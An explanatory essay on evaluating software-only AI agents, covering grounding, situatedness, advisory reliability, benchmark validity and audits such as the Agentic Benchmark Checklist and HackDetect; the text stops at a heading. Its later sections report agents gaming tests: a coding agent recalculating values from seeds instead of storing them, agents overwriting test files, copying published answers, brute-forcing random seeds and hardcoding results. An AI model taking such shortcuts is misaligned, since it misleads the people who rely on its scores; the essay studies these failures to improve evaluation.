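# Evaluating software-only AI agents: why current methods fall short and what a fit-for-purpose evaluation would measure

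## Agents without bodies, and how they are tested

A software agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that has no physical body and pursues a task over several steps through text, tools and other software. Examples include a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests, a customer-service system that looks up an order and issues a refund, and a research assistant that searches the web and then advises its user on a pension. Most software agents now in use are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. A robot may run on the same kind of model, but it has motors and cameras and acts on physical objects. A software agent acts by issuing commands and learns about its surroundings by reading the output.

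Developers mostly judge software agents by the share of set tasks they complete. An agent can score well on this measure and still have serious faults in grounding, situatedness or advisory reliability. Grounding is the degree to which an agent's words and actions match the sources it consulted and the actual state of the systems it works on. A poorly grounded agent may announce a booking that does not exist. Situatedness is the degree to which an agent finds out and uses the circumstances of the case. An agent that lacks it may apply last year's tax rule, or the rule of the wrong country. Advisory reliability is the degree to which people who rely on an agent's advice can expect to be better off, and to know when not to rely on it. An agent with low advisory reliability may leave people who follow its advice worse off.

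Writers call these systems "unembodied", "disembodied" or "non-embodied", and the terms usually mean the same thing. *Unembodied Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page on the directory site Meta-Guide, uses the first term and sorts the systems by role. Interface agents, such as chatbots, connect a person to another system. Task agents pursue a narrow goal such as booking a service, advisory agents offer judgments or recommendations, and coordination agents direct other software. One product can fill several roles. A travel assistant that recommends a flight and then books it needs one kind of test for the recommendation and another for the booking.

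The word "agent" is less settled. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition, even among the leading companies. OpenAI stresses that an agent accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own processes and tool use. The label may cover a system that only calls a tool, one that pursues a goal over many steps and one that adapts its behaviour over time. These systems need different tests, so an evaluator has to begin with what the system can do.

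### When a program counts as situated

Software agents are older than language models. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Washington built "softbots", short for software robots. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes one called Rodney, which worked inside the UNIX operating system. Rodney acted through commands that changed something, such as the one that compresses a file, and sensed its environment through commands that returned information, such as the one that lists the files in a directory. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a version that could also send mail, transfer files and query the internet's early search services.

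A software agent counts as situated if its environment changes and it can sense and alter that environment. Rodney met all three conditions. People logged in and out, renamed files and deleted them, so what Rodney had learned kept going out of date and it had to check again.

Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, also treated sensing and acting as the core of being situated, and they accepted the internet as an environment. They contrasted situated agents with MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing blood infections, which received all its information from a user and only gave advice back. They called this "disembodied" intelligence, a narrower use of the word than the usual one. By their standard, a chatbot that answers a medical question from memory is not situated either. A chatbot with web search can sense its environment, but it still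 changes the world only through the person it advises. An agent that only advises leaves no altered file or database for a tester to inspect, because its effects depend on what the person does next.

Whether an agent is situated is nearly a yes-or-no question, but an agent can use its position more or less well. A tester can probe this by changing the date or the user's country and checking whether the agent's answer changes too.

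### Does grounding need a body?

Harnad (1990) argued in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* that a program that handles only text cannot be grounded. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would find unknown signs explained by other unknown signs, and would never reach the things they refer to. Harnad argued that a computer that manipulates symbols by their shape is in the same position. Its symbols, like the marks in a book, have meaning only because people interpret them. Harnad proposed grounding symbols through the senses. A system would keep image-like traces of the shapes that horses cast on its sensors, learn which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the word "horse" to the result. More abstract symbols could then be built from these elementary ones.

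Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), arguing that an intelligent system must connect to the physical world through sensors and motors, and that typed input and output do not count. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he gave two reasons why a body is critical. First, without physical contact, symbols are explained only by other symbols, without end. Second, the designer of a simulation can assume that perception works well and that actions have their intended effect, while the builder of a robot finds out whether they do. Brooks wrote that a physical test leaves "no room for cheating", meaning self-deception, though he conceded in a footnote that researchers can still simplify a laboratory to suit the robot.

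Oren Etzioni, who led the softbots work, answered the argument about proof in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993). He argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, because operating systems and databases are also real environments. Experiments in them cost less and are easier to repeat, and researchers can study problems such as planning with incomplete information without first solving vision and movement. Etzioni seems to have been right about proof. A live file system presents situations that the tester did not design, and people can lose their files. But his reply does not answer Harnad's dictionary argument, because when Rodney lists a directory, it gets back more text.

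In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) try to close that gap. They define grounding as assigning symbols consistent, causal values based on things outside the symbols, and embodiment as being present in physical space. Intelligence, in their account, consists of motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and the ability to learn from experience. Of these, only prediction can do without grounding, since language models already predict text extremely well from its statistics. An agent cannot prefer one state to another unless something beyond the symbols makes that state better, and it cannot learn what causes what unless it acts and receives feedback that follows consistent rules. A digital environment can meet both conditions, so neither requires a body.

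As an example, Ma and Narayanan imagine an agent that tries to earn money online by selling code fixes and small programs. A cooperative human transfers the funds and gets it past websites' bot checks. The helper weakens the example, because the agent relies on the helper's body and legal identity whenever it needs them. Ma and Narayanan also concede that experience in a body may be the only practical route to physical intuition, and that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. The second concession is large because someone who counts any loop of sensing and acting as embodiment could accept nearly every step of the argument and still reject the paper's title.

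Part of the trouble is that "grounding" has several meanings. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five:

- referential grounding, which ties a word to the thing it stands for;
- sensorimotor grounding, which ties it to sights, sounds and movements;
- relational grounding, which ties it to other words;
- communicative grounding, by which speakers make sure that they mean the same thing;
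- epistemic grounding, which ties statements to a store of information.

Harnad's solution is sensorimotor grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one representation inside the system to another, and doesn't explain what connects the image of a horse to the horse itself. They regard referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, as the central problem. They argue that some language models may have it without a body, particularly models further trained on human feedback, because that training history connects the models causally to the world. Theirs is not the usual view, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still presents text as ungrounded, like any other symbol.

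No test of an agent's behaviour can decide between these positions. A thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller helps show why. An octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages and begins to answer in their place. Bender and Koller predicted that it would fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now often give plausible replies to such questions, so the prediction looks doubtful. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story with an octopus that nobody ever detects, which still leaves open whether its messages mean anything to it.

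Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, have the same limit. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) describes one built around an invented word, "kluben". A good answer is evidence that a model can relate a new word sensibly to words it already handles, which is relational grounding, but not that it can connect the word to a real thing, because klubens do not exist.

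Other parts of the dispute can be tested without deciding what the word "reservation" means to the agent. A tester can compare an agent's statement with the document it cites, or its report of a booking with the airline's database, and can check whether the agent asks a question when two files fit the user's description. A tester can even measure whether a body helps with a particular task by comparing systems that have one with systems that do not.

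### Failures that nobody sees

The lack of a body can also make an agent's failures harder to notice. When a robot drives into a chair or drops a cup, anyone in the room can see it. A software agent's failure may exist only as an entry in a record, which someone has to think to check.

Etzioni and colleagues gave a good example when explaining Rodney's design. Suppose a user asks the agent to find the file named "core-dump". A planner that only has to make the goal true can rename the user's unfinished paper "core-dump", and a simple check will confirm that a file of that name exists. People often delete files like that, and if the user does, the paper is lost. To prevent this, the designers added one type of goal that the agent had to achieve by finding information without changing it, and another that forbade it to touch certain things at all.

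The difference between robots and software is one of degree, since programs often stop with an error message and a robot can do damage that takes weeks to appear. A computer can also record every command an agent issues and restore the starting conditions for another attempt, which helps testers. But the record is useful only if somebody decides what to check, and even a perfect record is not enough to evaluate advice. If a person follows bad advice and misses the deadline for a benefit claim, the agent's files will not show the loss.

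### The parts of an agent test

Every test of an agent has the same basic parts, and a fault in any of them can spoil the result. The names of the parts vary a little. For example, Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and a log a "transcript".

A test starts with a task, which consists of an instruction, a starting point and a criterion of success. One of Rodney's tasks was to compress, at midnight, all files larger than 10 megabytes that nobody had modified for more than a week. A tester can list beforehand which files should end up compressed and, just as usefully, which should not.

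The environment is everything the agent can sense or change during the test, and it may include simulated people. In τ2-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, a language model plays an airline or shop customer while the agent under test tries to help.

An agent's model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, so any test of an agent tests the model and harness together. Anthropic also uses "harness" for the separate system that sets up the tasks and collects the results. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, an article from the software vendor Arize, describes a harness defect that exaggerated a newer model's improvement over an older one. The newer model tended to add a limit to its database queries, which in that test let it avoid the defect. Much of the improvement disappeared after an Anthropic employee fixed the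 defect.

A run is one attempt by the agent at one task. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so an agent that books a flight correctly on Monday may fail at the same request on Tuesday. Testers therefore have to repeat their runs, and they have to reset the environment before each one. Otherwise, on a second run of its midnight task, Rodney would find the large files already compressed.

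The log records every message, tool call, result and change in a run. In a refund task, the final database may contain the correct payment even if the agent didn't first verify the customer's identity. A tester can check the log to see whether it did. Lassiter and Bent describe a shared testing platform, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose builders added automatic log analysis because agents often exploit shortcuts that ordinary evaluations seldom detect.

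The grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, decides whether the run succeeded. Programs are fast and consistent but can reject a valid solution that their designers did not foresee. Anthropic reports that during a τ2-bench booking task, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result, but the grader marked the run as a failure.

Finally, the score condenses the grades from many runs into a number. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a post on Google's developer blog, engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) write that developers often adjust a coding agent's harness, run a large benchmark and see the combined score move by a few percentage points without knowing why. They argue that tests aimed at a single expected behaviour are often a better guide to whether that behaviour occurs.

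## Stating what the evaluation has to show

An evaluation is fit for purpose when its results help somebody make a particular decision, such as whether to release an agent, whether to widen its permissions or which of two agents to choose. Results that help with one of these decisions may be a poor guide to another.

A hypothetical city has a permit agent for residents who want to alter their homes. The agent reads the building rules, looks up the resident's file and advises which permits the work needs. It can also submit an application or change an existing one. Before releasing the agent, the city needs to know how often residents would get wrong answers and how much harm those answers would do. Before letting the agent submit applications without a clerk's approval, the city needs to know what happens to the files when something goes wrong. If the city is choosing between this agent and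 a rival product, it may only need to know which does better on the same cases.

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, attribute much of the confusion over benchmarks to people treating different objectives as interchangeable. Developers who have just changed a system want to know whether they broke anything, so a change in the score matters more to them than its level. Buyers want a ranking, and researchers want to measure abstract abilities such as reasoning. El Filali and Bedar consider the researchers' aim the shakiest because such abilities have no widely accepted definition, even in people.

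Accurate records can mislead in the same way if they were collected for another purpose. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes this problem in deployed systems. The city's website might count how many of the agent's applications arrive with every field filled in, but residents could still be applying for the wrong permits.

### Turning the decision into a claim

No test result would contradict the claim that "the agent is ready." In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) borrow a remedy from psychological and educational testing. The evaluator first states the conclusion the scores are meant to support and lists the conditions under which it would follow from them. The evaluator then gathers evidence for and against those conditions and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

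The city might start with the claim that its agent gives residents correct advice. For test results to support this, the test cases must resemble residents' questions, there must be enough cases, and the developers must not have tuned the agent on them. If the city then finds that nearly all its cases came from owners of detached houses, it can collect cases about flats or restrict both the claim and the agent to detached houses.

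A test could refute a claim such as "On questions from the past three months about detached houses, this version of the agent names exactly the required permits in at least 95% of cases." The "version" includes both the model and its harness.

Suppose the agent is right on 97 of 100 such cases. This result doesn't refute the claim, but it supports it only weakly, because an agent with a true success rate of 94% would do at least that well about one time in seven. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a stricter rule for business agents. It requires a lower confidence bound, a figure that the true rate probably exceeds, to reach the target. For 97 out of 100, that bound is about 92% at the usual 95% confidence level, so the city would need more cases. The cases must also be ones that nobody used while developing the system, and if the developers change anything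 after seeing the results, they need a fresh set.

Even a well-supported claim is not enough to justify a decision. Freiesleben and Zezulka separate interpreting a score from acting on it. For acting, they add that the decision rule should reflect the costs and benefits of the action, treat different groups fairly, and not have worse effects on the wider system than the alternatives. The permit agent could reach 95% overall while most of its failures fall on residents who write in Spanish. The city might also close its telephone line once most people use the agent, leaving the rest with nobody to ask.

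### What a success rate measures

Construct validity is how well a test score supports a claim about the property the test is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The sample ends in 2024, so it provides little evidence about the newest agent benchmarks, some of which also have flaws.

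Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. Their example is ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what a photograph shows. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original procedure, the models did about 11% to 14% worse but ranked in the same order. The original scores were therefore a fair guide to which model was better, though a poor one to how often any of them would be wrong on new photographs. Scores like these might be enough for a city choosing between two permit agents, but not for one promising residents a certain error rate.

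A single success rate also doesn't show what kinds of failures remain. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that it counts a harmless formatting error and a deleted file the same way. It also can't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same kind of task from one that fails at random. If the permit agent fails only on questions about swimming pools, the city can send those questions to a clerk, but it can't do this if the same number of failures occur at random.

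A correct answer also does not show where the answer came from. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) illustrates this with a research task whose data point to answer A. An agent that follows the data and one that ignores them both answer A and get the same score. The tester then changes the data so that they point to B but keeps the benchmark's original answer key. The agent that ignores the data and repeats A still gets full credit, while the one that follows them gets zero.

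Agents make these old problems worse. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report on an October 2025 workshop of more than 40 experts at the Brookings Institution. They write that many evaluation practices date from the time of static or narrowly scoped models and suit agents badly. An agent acts over time, changes its surroundings and deals with people, and its early mistakes can compound. A single accuracy score on a fixed benchmark also doesn't show how much an agent's results vary between runs. They recommend trials in settings close to real use, followed by monitoring, and warn that simulated people are poor stand-ins for real ones.

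The Brookings report records expert opinion and contains no new measurements. Its comparison of the field to the Wright brothers' first flights is more than a year old, and agents have improved a great deal since. But the argument about static tests doesn't depend on how capable agents are, because a better agent still acts on files and people that a fixed set of questions leaves out. The US standards agency NIST likewise says in AI 800-2, its guide to automated benchmarks, that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective, although they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time or expertise.

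### The requirement gap and the model gap

An evaluator can write a precise claim, test it properly and still miss what people wanted. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*. They built Jitskit, a set of coding agents that writes key-value stores, which are simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. After about 12 rounds without progress, Jitskit reported a version roughly six times faster.

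A reviewer was surprised by the gain and read the code. The benchmark generated each value by a fixed formula from the key and a small seed, and the agent had worked this out. Its store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever the test requested it. The recalculated values matched, so the store passed its correctness checks without ever having stored the values.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish two gaps. The requirement gap is whatever the written requirements leave out or get wrong about what people want. In this case, nobody had written that a store must keep whatever values its users supply, because it seemed too obvious to mention. The model gap is the difference between the conditions testers assume and those in production. "Model" here means a picture of the environment, not an AI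 model. The test values followed a formula, unlike the values real users supply.

Narrowing one gap can leave the other open. If the developers had added the storage requirement but kept the predictable values, the store would still have returned the right answers and passed. Unpredictable values would have defeated this trick, but a store that lost all its data when it restarted might still have passed. Liu and colleagues recommend both hidden randomness in the values and checks such as restarting the store.

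Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally prove that either gap is closed. People often recognise what they want only when they see a case, such as an agent's first refund of more than a thousand dollars. Testers can add more conditions to a test, but they cannot use the test itself to confirm that it covers everything important, and the world may change the day after. Tightly bounded tasks are exceptions. For example, an engineer can state exactly what a circuit for adding two 8-bit numbers must output for every possible input. The argument does not establish how wide the gaps are in any given product, and sometimes they may be too small to matter.

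In the permit agent's case they could be wide. City staff might write test questions in full sentences, with the correct address, while a resident types "can i put a deck out back". Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, compares this kind of mistake to testing a medical device only on trained nurses when it is meant for patients. Lorica also warns that exceptions can disappear when a company turns its policies into instructions for an agent. Suppose the city's rules exempt small sheds except in flood zones, and the instructions leave out the flood-zone exception. The agent could follow its instructions and still give wrong advice, and a grader that relied on the same instructions would mark the advice correct.

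### Whether a person checks the output first

Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system if it succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. A programmer who reads an assistant's code before using it can catch many of its mistakes, but when nobody reviews the output, every mistake takes effect. The claim therefore has to specify who reviews what. If people review the work, the claim is about them as well as the agent.

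Chatrath and colleagues give a formula for the simplest arrangement, in which the agent finishes its work and the system either accepts the result or sends it to a person:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here R is the success rate of the agent and its reviewers together, c is the share of cases the system accepts without review, a is the success rate among those cases, and h is the success rate among the cases people review.

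Suppose the permit agent prepares 80% of applications correctly. The system accepts 60% of them without review, and 90% of those are correct. Clerks review the other 40%, of which the agent got 65% right. If the clerks raise that figure to 85%, the total is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.85, or 88%. If they approve whatever they see, the total stays at 80%. To reach a target of 85%, leaving aside sampling error, the clerks must get at least 77.5% of the reviewed cases right. The city can test whether its clerks do so.

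How an agent is combined with human review can matter more than the agent's accuracy score. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records, using each agent's stated confidence to decide which results a clinician should review. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to meet the same 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. These figures rest on an assumption about how well reviewers perform, so a hospital with tired or hurried clinicians could get a worse result.

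When the permit agent advises a resident directly, the only reviewer is the resident, who asked because they didn't know the rules.

### Four claims about the permit agent

Suppose the city is deciding whether to release the agent for questions about detached houses. Residents will read its advice directly and confirm each application before the agent submits it. The city could test the four claims below. The percentages are invented, and a real city would set them according to how serious each kind of error is.

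| Property | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | In at least 98% of requests to submit or change an application, the database ends up with the application the resident confirmed, and no other record changes. | Missing, duplicate or wrongly altered applications |
| Grounding | At least 99% of the agent's statements about rules and files match the rule or file it cites, and every submission it reports is in the database. | An invented rule, or a reported submission that never happened |
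| Situatedness | In at least 95% of cases, the agent finds and uses the facts that decide the answer, such as the property's zone, its existing permits and the rules now in force. | The same advice after a tester changes the zone and, with it, the correct answer |
| Advisory reliability | Residents with the agent apply for the right permits more often than similar residents with only the city's website, and they usually reject the agent's advice or ask a clerk when it is wrong. | No improvement over the website, or residents who follow wrong advice |

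The last claim is about residents, so the city cannot test it by grading the agent's replies. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) proposes judging AI systems in general by how they change a user's ability to reach a goal, with separate results for different users, goals and contexts.

An agent can have one of these properties without another. Suppose the permit agent accurately quotes a rule that exempts decks up to 30 inches high, but the council lowered the limit to 18 inches last month. The quotation is grounded, because it matches the source the agent consulted, but it is not situated, because the agent did not find out which rule now applies.

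The agent may also use the circumstances well but give an ungrounded citation. For example, it may notice that a house is in a historic district, correctly advise the owner to get a design review, and cite a section of the rules that does not exist. A grader that checks only the list of permits will pass this answer.

Advice can also be true and fit the case but still do harm. Suppose the agent tells a resident that a new shed needs no building permit but that its wiring needs an electrical permit. The resident takes in only the first half and starts the wiring without a permit. Checking the reply against the rules and the resident's file will reveal nothing wrong. The city has to observe what residents do after reading such replies to discover the problem. It may then find that putting the required permit first prevents the mistake.

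Task success is separate again, since the agent can flawlessly submit an application for a permit that the resident does not need.

These distinctions help when something goes wrong. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Such advice could come from an invented rule or from a real rule that did not apply. Checking every citation against its source might fix the first fault but would not fix the second.

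The city should therefore keep the grades separate, even if it wants an overall verdict. Chatrath and colleagues do both, recording several measurements for each run and then defining success as a combination of them, such as a correct answer with no serious fault in how the agent reached it. The city also has to grade every property on the same runs. If task success, grounding and situatedness each pass in 95% of runs, the share of runs that pass all three could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how much the failures overlap.

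## Checking whether a test measures what it claims

Once the city has decided what to claim about the permit agent, it needs to test those claims. It can write its own tests or use a published benchmark, but either can give a wrong score. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) offer a procedure for finding faults in such tests, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They compiled it from 17 widely used agent benchmarks, published reports of faults and their own experience of building tests.

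The checklist has sections on task validity, outcome validity and reporting. A test has task validity when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity when a pass from the grader means that the agent completed the task.

Suppose the city wants to test whether its agent can work out which permits a garage conversion needs. If the resident's file already contains a clerk's list of those permits, an agent can copy it, so the test lacks task validity. If the grader passes any reply containing the words "electrical permit", it will pass an agent that writes "You do not need an electrical permit", so the test lacks outcome validity.

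### Checking the task

An auditor first looks at the tools and the environment. The task should state which tool versions the agent will have, and outside services should stay available throughout. If a service fails, the run should stop so that the outage isn't counted as the agent's mistake. Testers also have to reset the environment between runs and make sure the agent can't access the answers.

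Zhu and colleagues also advise freezing the environment when a benchmark is released, because later changes can break its tasks. In OSWorld, which tests how well agents operate a desktop computer, some tasks used live websites, and the graders looked for particular elements on the pages. By the time of the audit, changes to the websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section, which lowered one agent's measured success rate there by 28 percentage points. However, a frozen environment can't show how an agent copes with change.

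SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its test files in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list and overwrite them without the password. By replacing them with tests that always pass, the agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

The auditor then confirms that the answer key is right and that the task has a solution, preferably by writing a program that solves it. The auditor also looks into odd results, since an easy task that every agent fails may be impossible, and a hard one that every agent passes may contain a shortcut. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications, had such a shortcut. In one type of attack, the agent was supposed to make the application contact a forbidden server, but agents could contact it directly. After the auditors blocked direct access, success rates fell by 10 percentage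 points.

### Checking the grader

The right checks depend on how the grader works. A grader that compares text should accept a correct answer in different words and reject a reply that lists every possible answer.

A grader that runs code needs inputs that can expose mistakes. Suppose a function should turn negative numbers into zero and leave other numbers unchanged. If the test contains only negative numbers, a program that always returns zero will pass. KernelBench, in which agents write fast programs for graphics processors, had a subtler version of this fault. Its grader tested each program on arrays of random numbers but never changed the arrays' shapes or their layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

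Other graders inspect the final state of a database or file system. For these, the auditor should list every acceptable final state and specify which records must stay unchanged. These states should also be hard to reach by accident.

Tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ2-bench, were sometimes too easy to pass. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that sends only empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it scored 38%, beating an agent built on the language model GPT-4o, which scored 35%. An agent that pasted the entire database into its reply could pass these tasks and also the few in which the grader checked for a piece of text, for a total of 40%.

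Running a do-nothing agent is therefore an easy way to check any benchmark. The city should run one on its own tests, because some residents will ask for permits that the rules don't allow. If the do-nothing agent passes those cases, the grader should also check whether the agent explained the refusal correctly.

### What the 2025 audit found

The checklist's reporting section covers what outsiders need to interpret a score. Developers should publish their data and grading code, protect the test against leaks and state which ability it measures. They should also estimate how much any known faults could change the results, and report statistical uncertainty and baseline scores.

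Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to the versions of ten popular benchmarks then in use. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. The developers of eight of the benchmarks had not acknowledged weaknesses in design or implementation.

These counts don't show how serious the flaws were. In WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites, the flaws inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points, while a flaw in SWE-Lancer could let an agent get full marks without doing any work. On CVE-Bench, the checklist helped cut the overestimate by 33 percentage points. Most of those points came from a grader that searched a database log for a certain command without checking that the command had ever run.

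### Repairs since the audit

*SABER* (2025) reports contradictory booking policies in τ-bench's airline tasks, and shop tasks in which the customer asks to "pay with the credit card" despite having several on file. It also presents a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard now uses a reduced set, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks. Some of the excluded tasks had answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids cancelling.

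Sierra, the software company that maintains the benchmark, added corrections from outside audits to the March 2026 version, according to its *𝜏³-Bench*. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that the new version changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks but left some ambiguous rules in place. Two tasks depend on the same clause of the airline's policy, but the correct answer is now to allow a workaround in one and to refuse one in the other. Sierra settled each case by changing the simulated customer's instructions, so anyone who writes a new task about that clause will face the same ambiguity.

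Terminal-Bench, in which agents work through a computer's command line, also needed repairs. In May 2026, the Terminal-Bench team (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Nine had broken because outside software or services had changed, and eight allowed too little computing power or time for at least one valid solution. In others, the tests didn't match the instructions. One task's instructions specified a query in one database language, but its tests required another. After the repairs, the measured accuracy of one agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, rose by 12.1%, and agents solved every previously unsolved task at least once.

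A benchmark's answer key can also contain errors for years. BIRD, one of the ten benchmarks in the 2025 audit, tests whether a system can turn a question into a database query. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that 48 of 100 randomly sampled BIRD examples needed correction. In 41, the query in the answer key was wrong.

### Whether agents take the shortcuts

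The flaw in SWE-Lancer allowed agents to cheat, but it doesn't show that any agent on a leaderboard did. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed an audit to find out what agents actually do. They call a test's protocol valid if an agent needs the intended ability to earn its score. The protocol covers everything from the task to the score, including what the agent can see and change, what feedback it gets and how the grader awards credit.

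A shortcut makes a score misleading only if the test exposes it, the agent uses it, and the grader gives credit for the result. If an agent reads a hidden answer file but doesn't use it, the score may still be sound. A score may also be misleading when the agent tried no trick, for example if a faulty grader gives full marks to an empty submission.

The audit, called HackDetect, takes place after the runs have finished:

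1. The auditor collects the benchmark's rules, the log, the submitted work and the score record, and establishes what the agent was allowed to use.
2. A filter picks out suspicious events in the log, erring on the side of too many.
3. A language model examines these events one at a time. It judges whether the test exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it and whether the grader rewarded the result. It must cite the exact log entry or file for each judgment.
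4. The system checks these citations against the original records and rejects any that don't hold up.

Where a fair comparison exists, the auditor can also calculate how much the shortcut added:

G = S<sub>exploit</sub> − S<sub>intended</sub>

Here S<sub>exploit</sub> is the score with the shortcut and S<sub>intended</sub> is the score on the same task without it.

Shao and colleagues sort the shortcuts by what the test exposes. Some of the examples below come from tests they built to study a particular weakness.

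| What the test exposes | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A published answer | Asked to design a sorting method, an agent submitted the best-known published design and got full marks. | Disguise where the task came from, or use tasks with no published solution. |
| Hidden files | An agent could read the later, corrected code and the hidden tests. | Store evaluation files somewhere the agent cannot reach. |
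| The way the test generates its data | An agent tried about 200,000 starting values for a random-number generator until it could predict the best choice in every round. | Hide or vary the generator's settings. |
| Feedback during the test | Agents used repeated feedback to reconstruct a hidden target. | Limit feedback that gives away the score. |
| The grading process | In a speed test, an agent saved its answers during the warm-up and looked them up during the timed part. | Change the inputs and reset the environment before timing. |

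The audit covered 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks. Misleading scores were most common in Frontier Science, a set of research problems, where they appeared in 331 of 494 logs (67.0%). In most of those logs, the agent had found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. AutoLab had misleading scores in 24 of 36 logs (66.7%). No other group of logs had a rate above 21.7%, and five groups had no misleading scores.

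These rates are easy to misread. The Frontier Science logs came only from passing runs, and about a third of all 960 runs earned a misleading pass. Five other groups contained only logs that had already looked suspicious, so their rates are a poor guide to the benchmarks as a whole. Four of the five groups with no cases came from internal test suites, which outsiders would find hard to check. Shao and colleagues could measure the effect on the score in only five cases, where it ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1.

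Whether copying makes a score misleading also depends on what the score is meant to show. Frontier Science is supposed to show that an agent can derive a result independently, so copying the result from the paper defeats the test's purpose. The permit agent's job includes looking up the building rules, so finding the right section doesn't make its score misleading, but finding the answer key does.

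### What the logs reveal

A test of many agents can produce more logs than anyone could read. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web use, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. For their main log analysis, they used language models to search 1,634 logs from three benchmarks for particular behaviours, then checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand.

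In eight cases on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, an agent found the official answer online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. In two scientific benchmarks, agents sometimes wrote a plausible result directly into their code to pass the tests, without doing the calculation.

The logs also showed failures that can't be seen from a score alone. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card and scored zero, the same score they would have received for admitting that they couldn't complete the booking.

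Some of the problems lay in the tests. The official τ-bench software included an agent whose worked examples contained some of the actual test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results. Across the three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. These obstacles may not have caused all of those failures, but an evaluator should rule them out before blaming the agent.

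The choice of harness also affected the results. On the web benchmark Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with one harness and OpenAI models with another, so a comparison using only one harness could favour one company's models. Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that AI companies often publish coding scores with very little information about the harness, prompts and tools used.

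By October 2026, the leaderboard's data had grown to 29,923 runs and 54 models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) warns that adding more tasks won't always make the rankings reliable. If a model's position depends on its harness, more tasks with the same harness will only measure that combination of model and harness more precisely. Many combinations are also missing because the runs are expensive, and only nine models appear on every benchmark.

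### Checking a model that grades

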